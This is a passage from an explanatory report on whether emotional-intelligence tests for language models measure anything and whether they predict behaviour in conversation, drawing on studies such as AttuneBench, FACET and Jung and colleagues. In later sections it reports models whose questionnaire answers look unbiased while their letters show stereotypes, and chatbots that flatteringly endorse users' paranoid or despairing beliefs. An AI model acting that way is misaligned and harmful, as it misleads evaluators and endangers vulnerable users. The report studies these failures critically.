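Part of the reason for the low human correlations is that the tests are short and imprecise. If someone's score on each test depends partly on luck, the two scores can't agree closely even if both tests measure exactly the same ability. Psychologists estimate what the correlation would be without this random error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

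Coefficient alpha was 0.48 for the short STEM and 0.49 for the GECo management subtest, so correcting their correlation for unreliability means dividing it by √(0.48 × 0.49), or 0.485. This raises the correlation from 0.26 to 0.54 in one sample and from 0.50 to 1.03 in the other.

The second corrected correlation is above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. Chance explains much of the excess. With about 90 people per sample, the 95% confidence intervals for the observed correlations are roughly 0.06 to 0.44 for the first and 0.33 to 0.64 for the second. Alpha can also underestimate reliability, and so inflate the corrected correlation, when a test's items are designed to cover different things, as the management items are with their five ways of handling conflict. Combining the samples gives an observed correlation of about 0.39 and a corrected one of about 0.8. The two tests may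 well measure nearly the same skill, but the data are also compatible with a much weaker relationship.

Correcting all five samples in this way raises the average correlation between emotional tests from 0.32 to about 0.64. With an alpha of 0.80 for the vocabulary test, the average correlation with vocabulary rises from 0.24 to about 0.37. The corrected figures are more favourable to the established tests, since the gap between 0.64 and 0.37 suggests that these tests measure something in common besides word knowledge. The corrected figures are also less certain than the raw ones, because they combine errors in the correlations with errors in the alphas.

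The correction matters less for models if researchers average many runs, because averaging removes most of the random variation in a single run. But alphas from people can't be used for models, and a large correction can make weak evidence look strong. Contreras found that models' descriptions of their own verbosity correlated at 0.40 with people's ratings of it, and the correction raised this to 0.71. The 95% interval for the uncorrected figure ran from −0.18 to 0.70, so even the direction of the relationship was uncertain.

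### How much general capability explains

The first principal component of a set of mental tests is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. In people, it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it accounted for 90% across 19 language models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% across 156 models and ten tests.

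The share depends on which tests and models a researcher includes. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component accounted for only about half the variation in a larger collection. Anthropic's Claude models scored high on a small second component, which reflected strength at acting as an agent on a computer combined with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. Models of similar general capability can therefore have different profiles, and they could in principle differ in an emotional skill too. The analysis can't show whether they do, because none of the tests with the largest weights on either component concerns emotion.

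Suppose that two tests each correlate at 0.9 with general capability and have nothing else in common. They will then correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. To find out whether they share anything more, a researcher can predict each model's score on both tests from its general capability and correlate what is left over. If a model does better on EQ-Bench than its capability predicts, does it also do better than predicted on the STEU? The answer is the partial correlation:

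partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) / √[(1 − r_AG²) × (1 − r_BG²)]

Here r_AB is the correlation between the two tests, and r_AG and r_BG are their correlations with general capability. For an observed correlation of 0.85, the partial correlation is (0.85 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about 0.21. The table shows the partial correlation for other observed correlations, and how many independent models a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting it.

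| Observed correlation | Partial correlation | Independent models needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.58 | 22 |
| 0.81 | 0 | – |
| 0.85 | 0.21 | 176 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 34 |
| 0.95 | 0.74 | 13 |

Here, a correlation of 0.70 would mean that models scoring higher than expected on one test tend to score lower than expected on the other, even though 0.70 sounds like good agreement. A correlation of 0.85 would correspond to a partial correlation of 0.21, which would just reach statistical significance with about 90 models. However, a study of that size would miss a true partial correlation of 0.21 about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires 176 models.

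In people, vocabulary explains much less of the correlation between emotional tests. If two such tests each correlate at 0.24 with vocabulary, this accounts for only 0.06 of the observed 0.32 correlation between them. A fuller measure of intelligence would account for more, but probably a much smaller share than 0.81 out of 0.85.

The problem is especially severe for EQ-Bench because its scores correlate at 0.97 with MMLU. If the MSCEIT correlated at 0.90 with MMLU across the same models, its correlation with EQ-Bench would have to lie between 0.77 and 0.98, whatever either test measured besides general capability. Paech's proposed check would therefore produce a strong correlation even if the emotional parts of the two tests were perfectly negatively correlated.

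### What a partial correlation can get wrong

A partial correlation removes the effect of general capability only as far as the researcher has measured it. Suppose again that two tests each correlate at 0.9 with true general capability and share nothing else. If the researcher controls for a single exam that correlates at 0.95 with true capability, the partial correlation is 0.29 instead of zero. This is larger than the 0.21 in the example above, and all of it is an artefact of imperfect measurement. A combined measure that correlates at 0.99 with true capability would reduce the artefact to 0.08. A study therefore needs several varied tests of general capability, not just MMLU.

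Model size is another candidate for such a measure. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that the dominant factor that standard statistical methods extract from model scores appears to be a proxy for size. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences capabilities, which in turn influence scores, with room for measurement error. This statistical model removed the dominant factor and fitted the results better. However, companies often keep the sizes of their leading models secret, so a study that includes those models would have to rely on test scores.

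Controlling for general capability can also remove part of emotional understanding itself, which depends partly on careful reading and reasoning. A partial correlation near zero would mean that the correlation with the established test gives no reason to think EQ-Bench measures anything an ordinary exam doesn't, but it would not prove that EQ-Bench fails to measure emotional understanding.

General capability may not be a single ability. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the dominant component. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability improves performance everywhere. In the "contingent" one, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them. Both explanations predict much the same test scores. If the contingent explanation is right, two tests could correlate strongly across models without measuring any of the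 same skills, because the companies with the most money train for both.

### SECEU and EQ-Bench across nine models

No one seems to have run the check with an established test, but Paech did compare EQ-Bench with another machine test. Nine models had scores on both EQ-Bench and SECEU, the test by Wang and colleagues on which 100 is the students' average:

| Model | SECEU | EQ-Bench |
|---|---|---|
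| Oasst | 107 | 7.7 |
| Curie | 102 | 13.6 |
| text-davinci-001 | 107 | 15.2 |
| Koala | 83 | 24.9 |
| Vicuna | 105 | 32.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 114 | 39.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 91 | 43.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 103 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4 | 117 | 60.7 |

The correlation is about 0.22, which is low for two tests that both ask how strongly a character feels each of four emotions. If anything, their similar format should have raised it. But with only nine models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strong, absent or moderately negative.

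The appendices to Paech's paper, the source of this table, also give text-davinci-002 the higher EQ-Bench score of the two later davinci models, but the main results table reverses the two scores. Swapping them raises the correlation from 0.22 to 0.29. A few other scores also differ between the tables, and using the main results wherever possible gives a correlation of 0.24. These changes are small compared with the width of the interval. Leaving out GPT-4 has a larger effect, lowering the correlation to about −0.10.

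Paech attributes the disagreement to improvements in EQ-Bench, and points out that its scores agree much better with broad exams and with people's preferences between models. SECEU scores Oasst and text-davinci-001 above GPT-3.5-turbo, which does seem implausible as a ranking of emotional understanding. For most models, Wang and colleagues also kept only the best result from several prompts, which could have changed the ranking. However, a test's agreement with broad exams is not evidence that it measures emotional understanding.

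Paech's appendices also list eight models with both SECEU and MMLU scores, and the correlation between these is only about 0.27. With so few models, we can't tell whether SECEU measures something that general capability doesn't explain or its scores for these models are mostly noise.

### Related models, narrow ranges and leaked items

The sample sizes above assume that models are independent, but few are. Developers release models in families that share training data and methods, and build new models on old ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which covers 53 models from 31 families, allows for this by resampling whole families rather than single models when it calculates uncertainty. Most of the findings held when Contreras left out one developer at a time, but one of the five groups of questions changed substantially without OpenAI's four models.

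A sample that includes models from both 2020 and 2026 will also produce high correlations between unrelated tests, because almost any model from 2026 beats almost any model from 2020 at almost everything. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. It warns that benchmarks with results from a wide range of dates tend to correlate more highly. In Krakauer's data, the first component's share was 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four released from September 2024. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the drop is a reason not to assume that correlations from 2023 still hold.

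A researcher could avoid this by testing only recent models, but their scores may be too similar. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.80 across a wide range of models. If the researcher keeps only models whose scores on one of the tests vary half as much, the correlation drops to about 0.55. With a quarter of the original variation, it drops to about 0.32. This is a serious risk with the established tests, because Schlegel and colleagues' six models already averaged between 76% and 84%. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* excludes benchmarks on which the best model is barely ahead of the median one, and a study of emotional tests would need a similar rule.

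In a rough calculation from Schlegel and colleagues' published averages, the ten correlations between the five tests across those six models average about 0.3, close to the human figure. Oddly, the STEM, which tests managing emotions, correlates at only 0.27 with the GECo management subtest but at 0.91 with the STEU, which tests understanding emotions. Six models are far too few for firm conclusions, and the 95% interval for the 0.27 correlation runs from about −0.7 to 0.9.

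The STEM, the STEU and GEMOK-Blends correlate with one another at between 0.58 and 0.91, while every pair that includes a GECo subtest correlates at 0.27 or below. One possible reason is that the items of the first three tests are all available online. A model that had seen more of those items in training would tend to do better on all three tests, so their scores would correlate even if emotional skill played no part. Chance or the GECo's workplace setting could also produce this pattern.

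Paech published EQ-Bench's questions, and SECEU's items are online with their answer key. If a researcher correlated either test with the STEU, models trained on more of the web might score higher on both because they had memorized both. Exposure can also weaken the correlation if models were trained on one test but not the other. A researcher can't know in advance which effect is larger, so the only safe course is to use items that no model could have been trained on.

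### Correlations across runs, personas and people

Some researchers work around the shortage of models by running each model many times. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, gave GPT-4o and three other models a 13-item questionnaire on how useful and easy to understand product recommendations on Amazon are, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying there. Each model completed it 500 times, and 248 people completed it once each.

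Repeated runs normally produce nearly identical answers, so Li and colleagues varied them by starting each run with a random answer, from 1 to 7, to a randomly chosen question. The model then answered the remaining questions in random order, with all the earlier answers in view. If the first answer was strong agreement that recommendations are enjoyable, the model would tend to give later answers consistent with it.

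All four models' answers met the usual statistical criteria for discriminant validity, and all but LLaMA-2's met those for convergent validity. GPT-4o's alphas were above 0.9 on all three scales. Li and colleagues take this as support for using psychometric methods on language models. But the runs show only that the models have learned which opinions usually go together. GPT-4o doesn't find Amazon more useful in one run than in another, just as an actor's own opinions don't change from role to role. A correlation across its runs therefore can't show that a test picks up differences between GPT-4o and other models.

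Even as imitations of people, the models' answers differed in which factor better predicted intending to buy. In people, ease of use was a much stronger predictor than usefulness (0.65 against 0.22). In GPT-4o's runs, usefulness was the stronger predictor (0.46 against 0.30), and the other three models showed the same reversal. Li and colleagues count this as agreement with the human results because all the relationships were positive and statistically significant.

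*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) similarly used simulated responses, and constructed a full multitrait-multimethod table from two personality questionnaires. It set a sensibly strict standard for discriminant validity, requiring two measures of the same trait to correlate more highly than measures of different traits by over 0.40 on average. But if the simulated respondents come from one model, a good table shows that the model can play consistent characters and provides no evidence about how models differ.

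For an ability test, variation between personas is a fault. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) gave models information about the user before they answered items from the STEU and an adapted STEM. Nine annotators had first looked for items whose answers might reasonably depend on who the user was, and the researchers removed nine items from each test. The remaining items should have the same right answers for everyone. If a model did worse on both tests for some users than for others, scores on the two tests would correlate across personas, and the correlation would measure the model's uneven treatment of users.

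Researchers can answer the question about machines by correlating scores across different models, but a correlation between two tests doesn't guarantee that either one predicts behaviour. Jung and colleagues found that tests of sexism and racism correlated at 0.47 across models, much as theory predicts, yet the models' scores had weak or even negative correlations with how they behaved. Lv and colleagues found that models which recognised emotions well could still do badly in emotional conversations.

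Correlations across people can help show whether a machine test should be called an emotional-intelligence test at all. If people who do well on EQ-Bench don't also tend to do well on the MSCEIT or the GECo, that label is doubtful regardless of how models score. This study would be fairly inexpensive, and general capability would confound the results less than it does in comparisons across models. Even a strong correlation would leave open whether the test measures the same thing in models.

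### A study that could tell the explanations apart

Both kinds of correlation are necessary, so the same people and the same models should take both tests. A convincing study would have these parts:

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| People | At least 500 adults, who all take every test |
| Models | As many families as possible, released within about a year, with scores well below the maximum |
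| Emotional tests | The machine test and an established test, each in a multiple-choice and a written format |
| Other tests | Several tests of reasoning, knowledge and reading without emotional content, in the same two formats |
| Items | Unpublished, or newly written to match the originals and tried out on people first |
| Runs | One fixed prompt and at least ten runs per model, averaged |
| Analysis | Announced in advance, with related models grouped together |

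With 500 people, a correlation of 0.32 would have a 95% interval of about 0.24 to 0.40, which is precise enough to compare with the correlations for vocabulary and reasoning. The MSCEIT 2's items are not public, which makes it a good choice if MHS agrees to its use. Otherwise psychologists could write new items modelled on the STEU's, though they would have to check that the new version correlates with the old one in people. The written answers need human markers, or at least several different language models, so that one marker's preferences don't create the correlation.

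The number of models is the hardest requirement to meet. With 31 independent families, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of about 0.49. With 53 independent models, it would have the same chance of detecting one of about 0.38. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.21 would take 176 independent models, and that many may not be released within a year. A study of realistic size could therefore detect a strong emotional component shared by the two tests, but it couldn't rule out a weak one.

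Different results would support different conclusions:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| In people, the machine test correlates more with the established test than with vocabulary and reasoning | The machine test measures emotional intelligence in people |
| In models, the two tests correlate strongly but their partial correlation is close to zero | General capability explains most of the agreement, so the correlation is no evidence of a separate emotional skill |
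| In models, the partial correlation is clearly positive, but only between tests in the same format | The tests share a format or a marker's preferences |
| In models, the partial correlation is clearly positive across formats, but the two tests are unrelated in people | The tests share something peculiar to models, such as a style of training |
| The partial correlation is clearly positive across formats in models, and the result in people is also good | Both tests pick up an emotional skill, in machines as well as in people |
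| The tests are reliable but hardly correlate, in people or in models | At least one of them doesn't measure what its name suggests |

The result in the fifth row would be the best support for Paech's claim that EQ-Bench measures emotional understanding. It would not show that a model with a score of 117 understands emotions as well as a person with that score. Showing this would require evidence of measurement invariance, which correlations within either group cannot provide.

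A smaller version using only models would be possible now. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* provides its 53 models' scores on the 56 benchmarks, including scores on individual questions (a sample of 1,000 from each of the longer benchmarks). It suggests that developers of new tests use some of the same models. Someone could run EQ-Bench and an established test on those models and take the measures of general capability from the published data. Companies may have withdrawn some of the older models, and all 53 would need a fresh set of emotional items. But the comparison would include several times as many models as Paech's comparison with SECEU, and it would be the first such comparison to include an established test.

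## Whether test scores predict how a machine handles emotion in conversation

Two emotional-intelligence tests can agree closely without either one predicting which of two chatbots will do better with an upset customer. To find out whether a test predicts this, researchers need criterion evidence, which compares test scores with behaviour outside the test. Employers need the same kind of evidence for the tests they give job applicants. DeGeest and Schmidt (2011) define the predictive validity of such a test as its ability to predict later job performance, measured by a correlation.

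A researcher could give many language models the STEU, have each one talk to people who are upset, and correlate the scores with how well the conversations went. The closest existing studies either compare several emotional skills within one benchmark or compare behaviour with tests of something other than emotional skills.

### Eleven people and 200 conversations

*AttuneBench* is based on real conversations between chatbots and 11 American adults, five of whom reported a mental health diagnosis. The participants talked about randomly assigned topics such as debt, siblings and breakups. Before and after each conversation, they rated their mood from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely) on each of the 20 words in a standard questionnaire, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule. They could also mark any moment when their mood shifted, and name the emotion and its strength.

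Afterwards, participants answered at least ten yes-or-no questions about each of the chatbot's replies, such as whether it gave advice before asking any clarifying questions, and said what they would have preferred. The chatbot then wrote a second reply that took these preferences into account, and participants wrote a third and compared all three.

The researchers had 11 newer models work through the transcripts without seeing ahead. At each turn, a model drafted its own reply and predicted the participant's emotions, yes-or-no answers and favourite among the three replies. Mistral Large, itself one of the 11, graded the drafts. These are the results for seven of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

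| Model | Recognising emotions, with partial credit | Predicting what the participant wanted a reply to do | Predicting the preferred reply | Quality of its own drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Mistral Large | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
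| Grok 4 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

Of the 11 models, Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting which reply participants preferred and the worst at predicting what they wanted a reply to do. Three models scored below 0.50 on preferred replies, which is what guessing would score.

The researchers conclude that emotional intelligence splits into largely independent skills. Their correlations come from 2,200 results, one for each model in each conversation. Most of the conversations had only five or six exchanges, so each result depends heavily on chance, which lowers the correlations. A company choosing a model would rather know whether models that are better at one skill on average are also better at another. Rank correlations between the models' averages give a different picture:

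| Pair of skills | Across 2,200 results | Across 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions (exact matches only) and quality of drafts | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Recognising emotions (with partial credit) and quality of drafts | 0.12 | −0.28 |
| Predicting the preferred reply and quality of drafts | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Predicting the preferred reply and predicting what the participant wanted a reply to do | −0.10 | −0.36 |

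The first two rows score the same emotion predictions in two ways, yet one correlation is strongly positive and the other is negative. With only 11 models, the 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 0.1 to 0.9 and −0.75 to 0.4. The exact-match scores also hardly differed. Ten models scored between 0.133 and 0.141, and the other, Qwen, scored 0.106 and wrote the worst drafts. Scores this close together can't predict which model will reply well. AttuneBench therefore shows that a test of naming emotions is a poor way to choose between these models, but not that recognising emotions and responding to them are unrelated skills.

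There were also few participants, and three of them supplied 128 of the 200 conversations. Their answers contain some noise. When one participant tried weeks later to predict his own answers from an earlier conversation, he got 80% of the yes-or-no preferences right. Finally, participants never saw the newer models' drafts, so nobody knows whether those replies would have helped them.

### Good at naming emotions, bad at replying

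Lv and colleagues compared models' emotion recognition with their replies more directly. Their test, FACET, has 480 items in English and Chinese. The 300 items with a set answer cover perception (naming open and hidden emotions) and cognition (predicting emotions, choosing a socially suitable response and rating suicide risk). In the interaction items, the model replies to someone in distress, such as a user whose father needs risky heart surgery while the family argues about what to do. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the replies in pairs, and the results gave each model an Elo rating.

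| Model | Accuracy, English | Dialogue rating, English | Accuracy, Chinese | Dialogue rating, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 1041 | 64% | 1088 |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 949 | 63% | 825 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 1079 | 58% | 994 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 50% | 1080 | 54% | 1252 |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 1089 | 58% | 975 |
| Kimi K2 | 47% | 1263 | 52% | 1214 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44% | 1164 | 56% | 1054 |
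| GLM 4.5 | 44% | 1150 | 47% | 997 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 891 | 47% | 996 |

The three best models in English dialogue ranked sixth, seventh and eighth in accuracy. Across the nine models, accuracy and dialogue rating correlate at −0.08 in English and −0.25 in Chinese, though the Chinese figure changes to 0.07 without GPT-5. Nine models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

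GPT-5's low ratings also depend on the judge's instructions, which penalised stiff, list-like answers and required a clearer advantage for a reply of more than 300 English words to win. These criteria, written by psychologists, are sensible for comforting someone, but a user who wanted a plan might prefer GPT-5's list. In English, GPT-5 came second at helping users regulate their emotions and last at matching their tone and at sounding natural.

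The researchers checked the judge against three psychologists on 75 questions. Agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is reasonable but low enough that the judge's own bias could have affected the scores. No person took the test, and no user rated the replies, most of which answered a single message. The study gives good reason to test replies separately from emotion recognition, but it can't show how real conversations would go.

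### Is a single score justified?

A total score describes a test-taker well when those who do well on one part of the test tend to do well on the others. Someone with a high total is then probably good at each part, and changing how much each part counts makes little difference. If the parts are unrelated, the total depends on how much weight the developers give to each.

Overall scores on AttuneBench range only from 50.1 to 54.3 across the 11 models. The overall score gives nearly half its weight to judging replies and predicting preferences, and none to the quality of the model's own drafts. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first overall but tenth at predicting what users want a reply to do, where Mistral Large ranks first. The researchers advise against relying on a single number.

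These results come from leading models of fairly similar general ability. Across a wider range of ability, a single score could still separate weak models from strong ones. A company choosing between two strong models needs the separate results, or a total weighted for its own purpose.

### When a model's opinions don't match its behaviour

Jung and colleagues provide a clearer example of test scores failing to predict behaviour, though not for emotional intelligence. They gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then everyday tasks in which the same attitudes might show.

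For sexism, the models rated statements such as "Women are too easily offended," then wrote reference letters for 24 men and 24 women with matching ages and occupations. The researchers measured how much more often the letters used words like "confident" for men and "warm" for women. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to newcomers who described themselves as white or black, and the researchers compared how prosperous these were. For morality, the models gave advice on dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work.

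The questionnaire scores had weak or negative correlations with this behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on the sexism questionnaire but wrote the most stereotyped letters, so a company that relied on the questionnaire would have chosen the wrong model.

Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt question about women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. Capability may also explain part of the result for racism. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, showed almost no racial difference in its recommendations (0.01, against 3.21 for Qwen 2.5 72B), perhaps because it did not know which neighbourhoods were prosperous.

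The finding applies most directly to trait questionnaires such as the TEIQue, where a model also describes itself and its training also shapes the answers. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) found that even people's scores on two self-report scales of trait empathy did not reliably predict how empathically they wrote to a conversation partner, as rated by a language model.

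The safety-training explanation applies less well to the STEU and the STEM, since there is no obvious reason such training would change a model's answer about how Alfonso feels when his supervisor leaves. But a model also picks from fixed options on these tests and writes freely in conversation, which Jung and colleagues name as another possible cause of the mismatch. Their results make it unsafe to assume that an ability test predicts behaviour, but they don't show that it fails to.

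### The clinicians' objection

In *How Can We Make Supersmart Chatbots More Emotionally Intelligent?* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), the clinicians Frances and Ruffalo accept that chatbots outscore people on emotional-intelligence tests. They object that the tests measure knowledge about emotions, whereas psychotherapy depends on knowing when to validate what someone says. A good therapist accepts a patient's fear but gently questions the belief that the neighbours are plotting against them. A chatbot often endorses both, which feels kind but can make paranoia, suicidal despair or an eating disorder worse.

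A test with one answer per item would miss the harm that builds up as a chatbot keeps agreeing. Frances and Ruffalo propose a stress test in which chatbots and human clinicians respond to stand-ins for patients. Experienced therapists would rate the responses without knowing which came from a machine, and a chatbot would pass only if it did at least as well as the clinicians. They predict that current chatbots would "fail decisively", but give no results.

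Other studies support part of the objection. In AttuneBench, all 11 models were worse at recognising the emotions of participants with a mental health diagnosis, with an average score of 0.20 against 0.31 for the others. The comparison is between only five people and six, so the gap could reflect those individuals. On Lv and colleagues' suicide-risk items, accuracy in English ranged from 42% to 72%, and most models tended to overrate the risk when the signs conflicted. Frances and Ruffalo worry about the opposite error, but both can occur, because a model can recognise danger when asked to rate a case and still go along with a user in conversation.

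The best human in *HEART* ranked ninth among people and models, which is a reason to doubt that chatbots would fail so clearly. Even so, *HEART* concludes that models imitate the form of empathy better than its function, relying on warm, fluent wording and varying their approach less than people do. It compared individual replies, so it could not detect harm that develops over a long conversation.

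### Necessary but not sufficient

Defenders of the tests can reply, as Schlegel and colleagues argue, that knowledge of emotions is necessary for a good chatbot but not sufficient. Among high scorers, test scores could then have almost no correlation with how well a chatbot handles emotion in conversation, even though the knowledge matters.

Lv and colleagues' results are compatible with this. Kimi K2 got only 47% of the English items right and still came first in dialogue, so if this knowledge is necessary, the required level must be fairly low. A proper check would include models like the small ones that did no better than guessing on the STEU. They would probably converse badly too, but weak general language skills might be the cause.

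Defenders can also point out that human scores predict behaviour only modestly. *Affectively effective* cites two meta-analyses that found correlations of 0.16 and 0.21 between people's ability-test scores and their performance of job tasks. The second figure drops to 0.07 after allowing for other differences between people. In the first analysis, ability scores added to the prediction only in jobs that required a lot of emotional labour.

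Other meta-analyses report somewhat higher figures. *The relation between emotional intelligence and job performance* found corrected correlations of 0.24 to 0.30, depending on the type of test. Sánchez-Álvarez, Berrios Martos and Extremera (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Emotional Intelligence and Academic Performance*, found a correlation of 0.31 between ability tests and school performance, and 0.24 for self-report. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationships Between Emotional Intelligence and Employee Outcomes* found a corrected correlation of 0.22 between ability tests and employees' commitment to their organisation. But Grobelny et al. (2021), in *Emotional intelligence and job performance*, found that performance-based ability tests predicted job performance least well and self-report questionnaires predicted it best.

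A correlation of 0.21 helps little in choosing between two people. If scores follow a bell curve, the person with the higher test score will also do the job better about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Mayer and colleagues answer that ability tests still improve predictions of grades and job performance, and that high scorers have better social relations. Small improvements can be worthwhile for an employer who hires hundreds of people.

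This comparison shows that critics shouldn't expect a model's test score to predict its conversations closely, but the score may predict them less well than a person's would. The studies of conversation have tested nine and 11 models, far too few to detect a correlation as weak as 0.21. Job performance and grades are also indirect measures of how well someone handles emotion in conversation, since an employee can be good with upset customers and bad at paperwork.

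Developers also depend on tests less than employers do. An employer tests applicants because it can't watch them work for a year before hiring them. A developer can test a chatbot in thousands of trial conversations before release, and running all 11 models through AttuneBench cost only about $1,700. A written test is therefore most useful for working out why a conversation went wrong, for instance whether the chatbot missed a user's shame or recognised it and answered with a list of tips.
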